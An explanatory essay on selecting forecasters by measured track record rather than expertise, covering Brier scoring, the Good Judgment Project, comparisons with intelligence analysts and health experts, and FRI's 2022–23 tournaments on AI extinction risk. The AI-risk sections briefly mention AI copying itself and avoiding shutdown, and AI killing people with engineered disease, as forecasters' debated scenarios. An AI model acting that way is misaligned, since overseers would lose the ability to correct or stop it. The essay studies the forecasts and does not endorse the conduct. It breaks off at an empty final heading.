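# Selecting AI forecasters by measured track record rather than domain expertise

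## How is a forecaster's track record measured, and does it predict later accuracy?

Judgmental forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future events by weighing evidence, rather than relying solely on a formal model. Much of what researchers know about it comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers score the answers once the questions resolve, meaning the outcomes are known. A person's scored accuracy over many such questions is their track record. In tournaments on world politics from 2011 to 2015, a small group of entrants from a wide range of backgrounds kept beating the rest. That result led to a proposal for handling disagreements about how fast AI will advance or how dangerous it is, which is to trust people with strong track records, whatever their field, over domain experts, whose authority rests on training,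 research or work in AI.

Suppose a foundation needs a probability that AI systems will be able to do a particular job by 2030. It could ask a generalist who has answered several hundred scored questions about elections, wars and commodity prices, and has done far better than most people who tried them. It could instead ask an AI researcher who knows the technology well but whose forecasts have never been scored. Choosing the generalist makes sense only if past scores help predict future ones. If a good record is mostly luck, the researcher has the advantage of knowing the subject.

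### Scoring a forecast

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950. For each possible answer, take the gap between the stated probability $f_i$ and what happened, $o_i$ (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose an event happens. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. If the event had not happened, the first forecaster would have scored 1.28 and the second 0.72, so greater confidence improves the score only when the forecast favors the right outcome.

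Reporting a probability other than the one you believe does not help either. Someone who believes the chance is $p$ but reports $q$ can expect a score of $2[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2]$, which is smallest when $q = p$. Tournament organisers like the measure because honest reporting is the best strategy.

Raw Brier scores still mislead when people choose which questions to answer. A forecaster who answers only questions with near-certain outcomes will get low (good) scores without much skill. Researchers therefore standardise each score by taking its difference from the average score of everyone who answered that question and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. In a made-up example, forecasters average 0.10 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a score of 0.08 is 0.4 standard deviations better than average. On a hard question where they average 0.60, with a standard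 deviation of 0.20, a score of 0.32 is 1.4 standard deviations better than average and is therefore more impressive.

Scores also need to be corrected for timing. Tournaments let people revise their forecasts until a question closes, and forecasting gets easier as news comes in, so people who forecast late look better than those who forecast early. Averaging the score over all the days a forecast stood partly corrects for this. Some researchers also include the time left before resolution in their statistical models.

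### The ACE tournaments

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) in 2011. Five university-based groups recruited their own forecasters, devised their own methods and competed on the same questions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years.

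GJP found its volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, of whom 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. Their average age was 36. GJP paid volunteers $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and used public leaderboards to encourage competition.

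IARPA chose the questions, rather the research teams. Examples include whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) counts 481 questions over the four seasons. They provide a lot of evidence about forecasting over weeks and months, but none about forecasting over decades.

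GJP also ran experiments within the tournament, randomly assigning people to a training module of about 45 minutes on probabilistic reasoning or to no training, and to work alone or in teams that shared news and debated their reasoning. At the end of each season, it named roughly the top 2% by accuracy superforecasters and put them together in elite teams for the next season. The first 60 superforecasters formed five teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by how early or late people made their forecasts in the period a question was open.

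| Group, Year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that the superforecasters had slipped back towards the average since their first season. The team's later paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports the same for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

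This is weaker evidence for selection than it looks, because GJP also gave its top performers a title and talented teammates, and they responded with a great deal of work. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question on average, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions against 61. Frequent revision matters a lot when the score is an average over days. GJP did not keep a random half of its top performers out of the elite teams for comparison, so nobody can cleanly separate how much of their lead came from talent, teammates or effort. The random assignments do show that training and teamwork together lowered ordinary entrants' average score from 0.39 to 0.28 in the middle weeks. The remaining gap, from 0.28 to 0.19, reflects a mixture of talent, teammates and effort. The later paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

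Cleaner evidence comes from people GJP did not promote. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, excluded the elite teams and followed 743 forecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Their average raw score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the options. Forecasters' scores were consistent across questions, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.88. The researchers then picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when the average person had attempted 15 of them. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups differed by an average of 0.54 on the standardised scale, about half a standard deviation.

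Even that gap does not reflect talent alone. Many people kept the same training and team conditions in both years, and training and teamwork were both associated with better accuracy, so the best 100 probably included a disproportionate number of trained team members. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the view that success in political forecasting is a matter of luck.

### How much of a good season is luck

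Forecasters chosen for their top scores will, on average, score closer to the mean the next season, because part of their score was luck, which does not carry over. This is called regression to the mean. If the correlation between one season's scores and the next's is $r$, a forecaster who finished $z$ standard deviations better than average should, on average, finish $r \times z$ standard deviations better than average the next season.

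Estimates of $r$ for GJP vary. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the correlation between one year's performance and the next at 0.65 across all forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower correlations for leader-board ranks: 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. When they split each person's questions into two random halves, the halves correlated at 0.74, but the two halves were not a season apart. A range of about 0.4 to 0.65 therefore seems a safer guide for choosing forecasters on last year's results.

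For example, if scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters score on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean in the season for which they were selected.

- With a correlation of 0.45, their expected lead next season is 1.1 standard deviations, which is about the 86th percentile.
- With a correlation of 0.65, it is 1.6, about the 94th percentile.
- With a correlation of zero they would fall all the way back to average.

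So an employer who hires on one brilliant season should expect a good forecaster, and should not expect another season like it.

If accuracy correlates at 0.65 from one season to the next, only about a quarter of one season's top 2% would land in the top 2% again. But AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The elite teams and extra effort presumably account for much of the difference, unless GJP made the title easier to keep than to win.

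### Past results against psychological tests

IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, allowed a more direct test of selection. Its organisers assigned forecasters to research groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two of its seasons to compare identifying good forecasters through tests taken before they start forecasting with identifying them from their results as they come in.

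The tests covered numerical and abstract reasoning, thinking style and knowledge of current affairs. People also said how confident they were in their knowledge answers, which gave a measure of overconfidence. In the first season, the researchers sorted the questions by the date they resolved and estimated each person's skill from the first 10, then the first 20, and so on up to 80. At each step, they predicted accuracy on the 108 later questions from those estimates, the test results, background facts such as education, and counts of each person's activity. The second season followed the same plan with more questions and a very different crowd.

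| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 unpaid volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Differences in accuracy explained by tests and background alone | 14% | 11% |
| Explained with past results added | 57% after 80 questions | 53% after 200 questions |
| Correlation with accuracy on held-back questions, tests and background alone | 0.22 | 0.21 |
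| The same, past accuracy alone | 0.41 | 0.55 |

In both seasons, past performance became a better predictor of later accuracy than the tests once 20 questions had resolved. That count covers all the questions the tournament had closed, though not everyone had answered all of them. In the first season, past performance at that stage mostly meant diligence. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best single predictor was how many forecasts a person had made, which largely reflected how often they revised. Measured accuracy became the best predictor only after that. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and so differed less in effort, accuracy was the best predictor from the start. By a stricter statistical standard, which penalizes a model for every extra variable, adding past results did not clearly improve the model in the first season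 until 60 questions had resolved.

The figures in the table come from item response theory, the most elaborate of three ways of estimating skill. This method from educational testing adjusts for difficulty and timing and gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. After 80 questions in the first season, it explained 57% of the differences, against 34% for a plain standardised average. But a much simpler model that corrects only for difficulty and time did about as well on held-back questions, so a foundation keeping its own records could manage without item response theory.

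Selection also helps less when the aim is a good group forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts on the held-back questions, first with equal weights, then with more weight on people they expected to do well. In the first season, the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.271 with equal weights, 0.238 with weights based on past accuracy, and 0.239 with weights based on the tests and background facts. In the second season, the scores were 0.339, 0.324 and 0.331, in the same order. Most of the improvement came from having some way to tell strong forecasters from weak ones.

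All these questions were about geopolitics, and for many of them forecasters had to research topics they barely knew. Himmelstein and colleagues leave open how far the results hold when forecasters are experts in the field, as the foundation's AI researcher is.

### What else goes with accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five kinds: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour on the forecasting site, psychological disposition, and expertise. They gathered 89 correlations from 16 earlier papers, then measured many of the same signs in a group of 515 GJP forecasters who worked alone. The table shows the new measurements. When a sign depended on the questions a person answered, they measured the sign on half of those questions and accuracy on the other half.

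| Kind of sign | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Standardised Brier score | 0.74 |
| Agreement with others | Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | Revising in small steps | 0.45 |
| Behaviour | Revising often | 0.32 |
| Disposition | Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Disposition | Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Expertise: tested | Political knowledge quizzes | 0.10 |
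| Expertise: on the résumé | Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Expertise: self-rated | "How expert are you on this?" | 0.00 |

The last three rows bear on the choice between generalist and expert, and they measure different kinds of expertise. People who knew more were slightly more accurate. The combined quizzes correlated with accuracy at 0.10, single years' quizzes at up to 0.24, and the two quizzes that Mellers and colleagues analysed in 2015 at 0.18 and 0.20. Neither credentials nor people's ratings of their own expertise measurably predicted accuracy here. Results from medical research are similar. In two studies, the h-index, a measure of a scientist's publications and citations, correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.00 and 0.15.

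The zero correlation between advanced degrees and accuracy is weak evidence about expertise. Everyone in GJP had at least a bachelor's degree, and correlations shrink when people in a sample are similar, as Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge. An advanced degree in any subject is also a poor proxy for years of work on the topic being forecast. The finding is a reason for the foundation not to choose a forecaster by degrees, but finding out whether AI researchers forecast AI better than clever outsiders requires scoring both groups on the same questions.

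### Choosing people who have no record

Most AI researchers and most promising generalists have no scored forecasts. Building a record the GJP way takes about nine months and more than 100 questions. To cover that period, Atanasov and Himmelstein tried predicting accuracy without any resolved questions, using a statistical method that drops predictors that add too little. The method kept how close forecasters were to the crowd, how bold their first forecasts were and how they revised them, and it gave a small weight to the reasoning tests. It dropped political knowledge, degrees and self-rated expertise.

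The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to shorten the wait with a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with a few real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test explains 75% of the differences in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events. The reasoning tasks include sensitivity to base rates (how often things of a given kind happen) and updating a probability correctly on new evidence. Both predicted accuracy even after accounting for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as established superforecasters.

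The full score takes longer than an hour to produce, however. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a former GJP participant in the newsletter Telling the Future, reports that an earlier version explained a little over 60% of the differences between forecasters. The reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, and the forecasting questions took a month or more to resolve. That version was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. In the newer version, two thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would turn away a third of them. The test works best for initial screening, and an AI researcher can take it as easily as anyone else.

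## Did proven forecasters beat domain experts?

The records described so far compare forecasters with one another, so they cannot show whether a generalist with good scores would beat a specialist. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin separate three claims that people often conflate: that good forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple statistical models, and that they beat experts.

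Leech and Yagudin run a research consultancy called Arb, and Yagudin also co-leads a group of competitive forecasters, so they had no obvious motive to understate forecasters' skill. They are 99% confident of the first claim, which they call almost trivial because people who forecast as a hobby follow the news more closely than most. They are 95% confident of the second. They found surprisingly few studies of the third, and many were poorly analysed or lacked detail. Some studies used experts who had aims other than accuracy, or too few experts to produce a good combined forecast.

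### What Tetlock compared in 2005

People who doubt experts often cite Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the project ran for almost 20 years, according to Jason Collins's summary of the book. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses some of the data, reports that they forecast one to five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. The usual summary is that specialists did little better than chance, and no better than "dilettantes".

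Many readers, including Leech, remembered the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's book as talented amateurs. Leech checked and found that they were experts with PhDs forecasting outside their precise area, and that Tetlock defines the word only in the last appendix. They had not been chosen for past accuracy, and Yagudin adds that there was no known group of skilled amateurs to choose from at the time. The book therefore suggests that deep knowledge of one region adds little to a broad training in politics, but it does not test whether proven forecasters beat specialists. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so some kind of expertise evidently helped.

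### Where the 30% figure came from

A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. It goes back to David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in GJP, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. He named no study. Comparing one group's top performers with another group's average would favour the first group even if the two groups were equally good.

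The study that people later cited for the figure was still under way at the time. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues compared GJP with the analysts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Their 2015 paper circulated unpublished. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP and sells forecasts. They point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when the column appeared, and wonder whether Ignatius had seen results from the year before.

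Goldstein and colleagues found that GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts, but that method did not isolate superforecasters. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, nevertheless cited the study as showing that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%. Both leaders of GJP were among the paper's authors, so readers had good reason to trust the claim. Good Judgment's website and the first version of Leech and Yagudin's post also blurred the distinction between the winning method and superforecasters. A commenter, Tim Oliver, then objected that the method used thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed that Goldstein had not tested a pool made up only of superforecasters.

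### What Goldstein compared

The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on the government's classified network. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. This market used points instead of money. It attracted about 4,300 people and 190,000 forecasts before its funding expired in 2020 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022).

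GJP's best method involved no trading. It took recent probabilities from the general pool, gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and stronger test results, and then sharpened the combined figure by moving it towards 0 or 1. The reason for sharpening is that each person usually knows only part of what matters, which makes the average too cautious. A common formula turns an average of $p$ into

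$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. With $a = 2$, an average of 70% becomes 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.05; if it does not, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.43. Sharpening therefore pays, in this example, only if events that the crowd puts at 70% really happen more than about 77% of the time.

Goldstein and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using GJP's forecasts, which change the picture a good deal.

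| How GJP combined its forecasts | Accuracy against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted and sharpened pool | 34.7% better (Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23) |
| GJP's own prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

The second row is the closest to a like-for-like test. Leech and Yagudin's follow-up article, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), puts the fair gap at 10% in the amateurs' favour, which was not statistically significant. Nobody weighted and sharpened the analysts' forecasts in the same way as the amateurs', so it is unknown how much of the 34.7% gap would have remained.

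A contest on infectious diseases gives some idea of how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) scored several combinations of the same people's forecasts. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.331. Keeping only the most recent 30% of forecasts lowered it to 0.276, and adding weights and sharpening lowered it to 0.245, a 26% improvement over the plain average. A market is already more sophisticated than a plain average, so the analysts might have gained less from better methods.

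Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, which can make a method look better than it is. That probably matters little here, since several other GJP methods came within 2% of it.

Good Judgment has an indirect argument that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts even without a better algorithm. In the tournament's fourth year, GJP ran a market for superforecasters alone, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference between that market and the weighted, sharpened pool. If the pool beat the analysts' market by 34.7% in year three, and the superforecaster market matched the pool in year four, then a superforecaster market would presumably have beaten the analysts' market too. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from different years and different questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not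 show that the two methods are equally good. It also compares the top 2% of one crowd with all the analysts who chose to trade. A superforecaster market might have done less well against the top 2% of analysts.

### Were the analysts forecasting as experts?

Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting for the government, raised a different problem in reply to Leech and Yagudin. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, and perhaps they kept to their specialisms, or perhaps they used the market as a break from them. Ruhl argues that without knowing which, we cannot treat the market's prices as expert opinion. His objection weakens the 30% claim and, equally, any defence of experts based on the near-tie between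 the two markets.

The analysts in the market were not typical of their profession either. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, notes that they were a small, self-selected group who may have forecast better than their colleagues. Mandel was responding to a study that compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports. Reports tend to express likelihood in words, so the researchers had readers translate those words into numbers. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who forecast better themselves also produced better scores for the reports. The reports' measured accuracy therefore depended heavily on who read them. Samotin and colleagues treat the market's advantage over reports as established, but Mandel's doubts seem serious enough to leave the question open.

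Secret information sometimes helps. According to the IFP article, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February. One case isn't enough to show which group is better on average, but it is some evidence against Ignatius's suggestion that secrets add little.

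### Health professionals and skilled forecasters

Disease forecasting offers a cleaner comparison because the experts were answering questions in their own field. Sell and colleagues ran a contest from January 2019 to March 2020 in which 562 volunteers forecast case counts, the spread of outbreaks and similar outcomes for 19 diseases. Just over half of the volunteers worked in public health and another 15% in other health professions. Hypermind, which provided the platform, also invited people who had done well on its markets in politics and business. Of the 132 of these forecasters who took part, only 11 had a health background.

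Sell and colleagues conclude that both kinds of expertise helped, and they report the make-up of the ten best forecasters. That make-up is more informative when compared with the number of entrants of each kind. Two of the group sizes below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Background | Entrants | In the top ten | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecaster and health professional | 11 | 2 | 18% |
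| Skilled forecaster only | 121 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Health professional only | about 377 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Neither | about 53 | 0 | 0% |

Health professionals took seven of the top ten places, roughly in line with their 69% share of the entrants. Skilled forecasters took five places with only 23% of the entrants. People who belonged to both groups did best by a wide margin, and one of them came first. Ten people are too few to support precise conclusions, and the ranking also rewarded joining early and answering many questions.

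An unpublished extension of the study compared the groups as crowds, the comparison Leech and Yagudin most wanted to see. Skilled forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, a tenth of the advantage in the famous claim. Experts with forecasting experience did better than either group. The true gap between forecasters and experts in general could be larger, since health professionals who volunteer for a forecasting contest are probably more interested in forecasting than most of their colleagues. Hypermind's own staff helped run the study and had a commercial interest in finding a larger advantage for forecasters.

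Other pandemic studies often compare experts with people who have no forecasting record. For *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues ran a public contest in the summer of 2021 in which entrants predicted cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Self-described experts tended to be better calibrated than other entrants on cases, but not on deaths. Forecasters are well calibrated when their ranges contain the true figure about as often as they should. In an earlier British survey, the median expert expected 30,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and the median member of the public expected 25,000, according to CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*. The official toll was 75,346. Because these studies compare experts with the public, they don't show whether a foundation should prefer a proven forecaster to an expert.

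### Choosing experts by their record

After reviewing this evidence, Leech and Yagudin still guess in their IFP article that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability. They also give a practical argument for generalists that applies even if generalists are not better as a class. A client can look up a forecaster's scores, but usually has only degrees and publications to go on when choosing an expert. The client may therefore be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert, and the forecaster could be better even if the best expert is better still.

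The obvious remedy is to score the experts' forecasts. Ruhl thinks much of the promise of forecasting platforms is that they can show which experts to listen to more reliably than a PhD can. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in Leech and Yagudin's review did not include superforecasters, and argued for combining superforecasters with experts wherever possible. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it is hardly neutral, but the disease contest gives Hatch's advice some support.

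For machine learning questions, Leech and Yagudin suggest looking beyond generalists to competent practitioners who are excited about forecasting, then selecting among them by performance. Their main reason is that some questions are hard even to understand without technical knowledge. Questions about scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, are one example. They also expect machine learning researchers to be less hostile to forecasting if other researchers are doing it.

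It is unclear how much forecasting skill such people would need. Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise, some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly may be enough to match the best forecasters, but they give this only a 33% chance. They are 40% confident in the suggestion about machine learning itself, and in 2022 they had no scored comparison from the field to test it with.

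## How far apart were superforecasters and experts on AI risk in 2022, and why?

Between June and October 2022, FRI asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts the same questions about threats to humanity, including AI, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or long-run risks in general. A post on the AI results by FRI and Rose Hadshar swaps the two group sizes, but its tables list 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so 89 must be right.

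FRI looked for experts in university departments, company labs and organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts screened the applicants by their publications and work history. FRI accepted 80 experts, 32 of whom worked on AI.

### Four stages and two kinds of payment

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the format in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Participants first made individual forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated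 again.

Everyone had to estimate the main risks for dates up to 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

FRI paid for persuasive argument as well as accuracy, giving cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. For every date after 2030, FRI instead rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, because paying for accuracy is harder when the answer will not be known until 2100.

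### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for 2100. The rows for any cause come from FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and cover experts of every kind. The AI and nuclear rows cover only specialists in those subjects.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
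|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI eight times higher than superforecasters did. How much this gap matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake gives a result eight times larger with the experts' figure. For someone who only wants the risk of an AI catastrophe kept below 5%, the superforecasters' estimate is already low enough, but the experts' estimate would require a lot of work to reduce the risk. Karger advises running a calculation with both figures and being less sure of the conclusion if it changes.

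The two groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views through debate. In the initial private forecasts, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 6% and superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, those figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger gives even this movement little weight because people who debate in teams and read the same news do not change their minds independently. A commenter on FRI's announcement also notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19%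 of the superforecasters, and a median can shift when people leave.

### Base rates and arguments about AI

Superforecasters may have started from the base rate of human extinction, which has never happened, while experts may have started from arguments about AI in particular. The two groups' near-perfect agreement on natural causes fits this explanation. Asteroid strikes have left a long record to count from, and the experts gave no higher a number than the superforecasters, so they evidently didn't assign high probabilities to every disaster. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is.

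The two groups differed less in their expectations about AI's abilities than in their risk estimates. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. They disagreed much more about its effect on the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance.

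A survey after the tournament helps show how much these expectations matter. FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, whose estimate was still six times higher. When participants were instead asked to suppose a year of 15% economic growth, the medians were 1% and 3%. Disagreement about economic transformation may therefore account for a good part of the gap, though only 23 experts answered.

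The teams also argued about how AI could kill everyone. Those who thought it unlikely said that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or technology nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once. This dispute probably explains little of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, very roughly, that experts gave a one in four chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, and superforecasters nearly one in five.

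### Who chose to take part

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. One recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the movement's forum. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with FRI, expects that the tournament's disease experts were more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

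Better recruitment would not remove the problem. People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to study the danger, and people who find the idea absurd will work on something else. A survey of AI risk researchers would therefore produce high estimates even if the risk were tiny, but it would also do so if the arguments were sound and convinced most people who studied them. Self-selection gives a reason to discount the experts' estimate but does not show that it is too high.

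Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away too, because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them.

### Thin engagement, and a second attempt

Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one wrote that replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details, and that the dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another had wanted video calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Karger remembers experts citing the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

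FRI tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more discussion, in a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

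The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. FRI had picked people because they disagreed strongly, so these figures do not represent experts and superforecasters in general. The lack of movement is more informative, and misunderstanding is a poor explanation for it because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Even the worried group's small shift was partly due to outside events, as three of the six who lowered their estimates said the reason was the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

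Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly wanted ones that would resolve by 2030. To show how strong the better cruxes were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%; if it does not, it falls to 0.41%. The weighted average of the two is still 1%:

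$$0.2 \times 3.37\% + 0.8 \times 0.41\% \approx 1\%$$

It has to be, because a forecaster who expected to end up higher on average should already have raised the estimate.

The two groups' best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

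Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being.

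The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many logical steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans' arrival was to large mammals on most continents. Neither approach is plainly a mistake, and eight weeks of discussion did little to change either.

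### Very small probabilities

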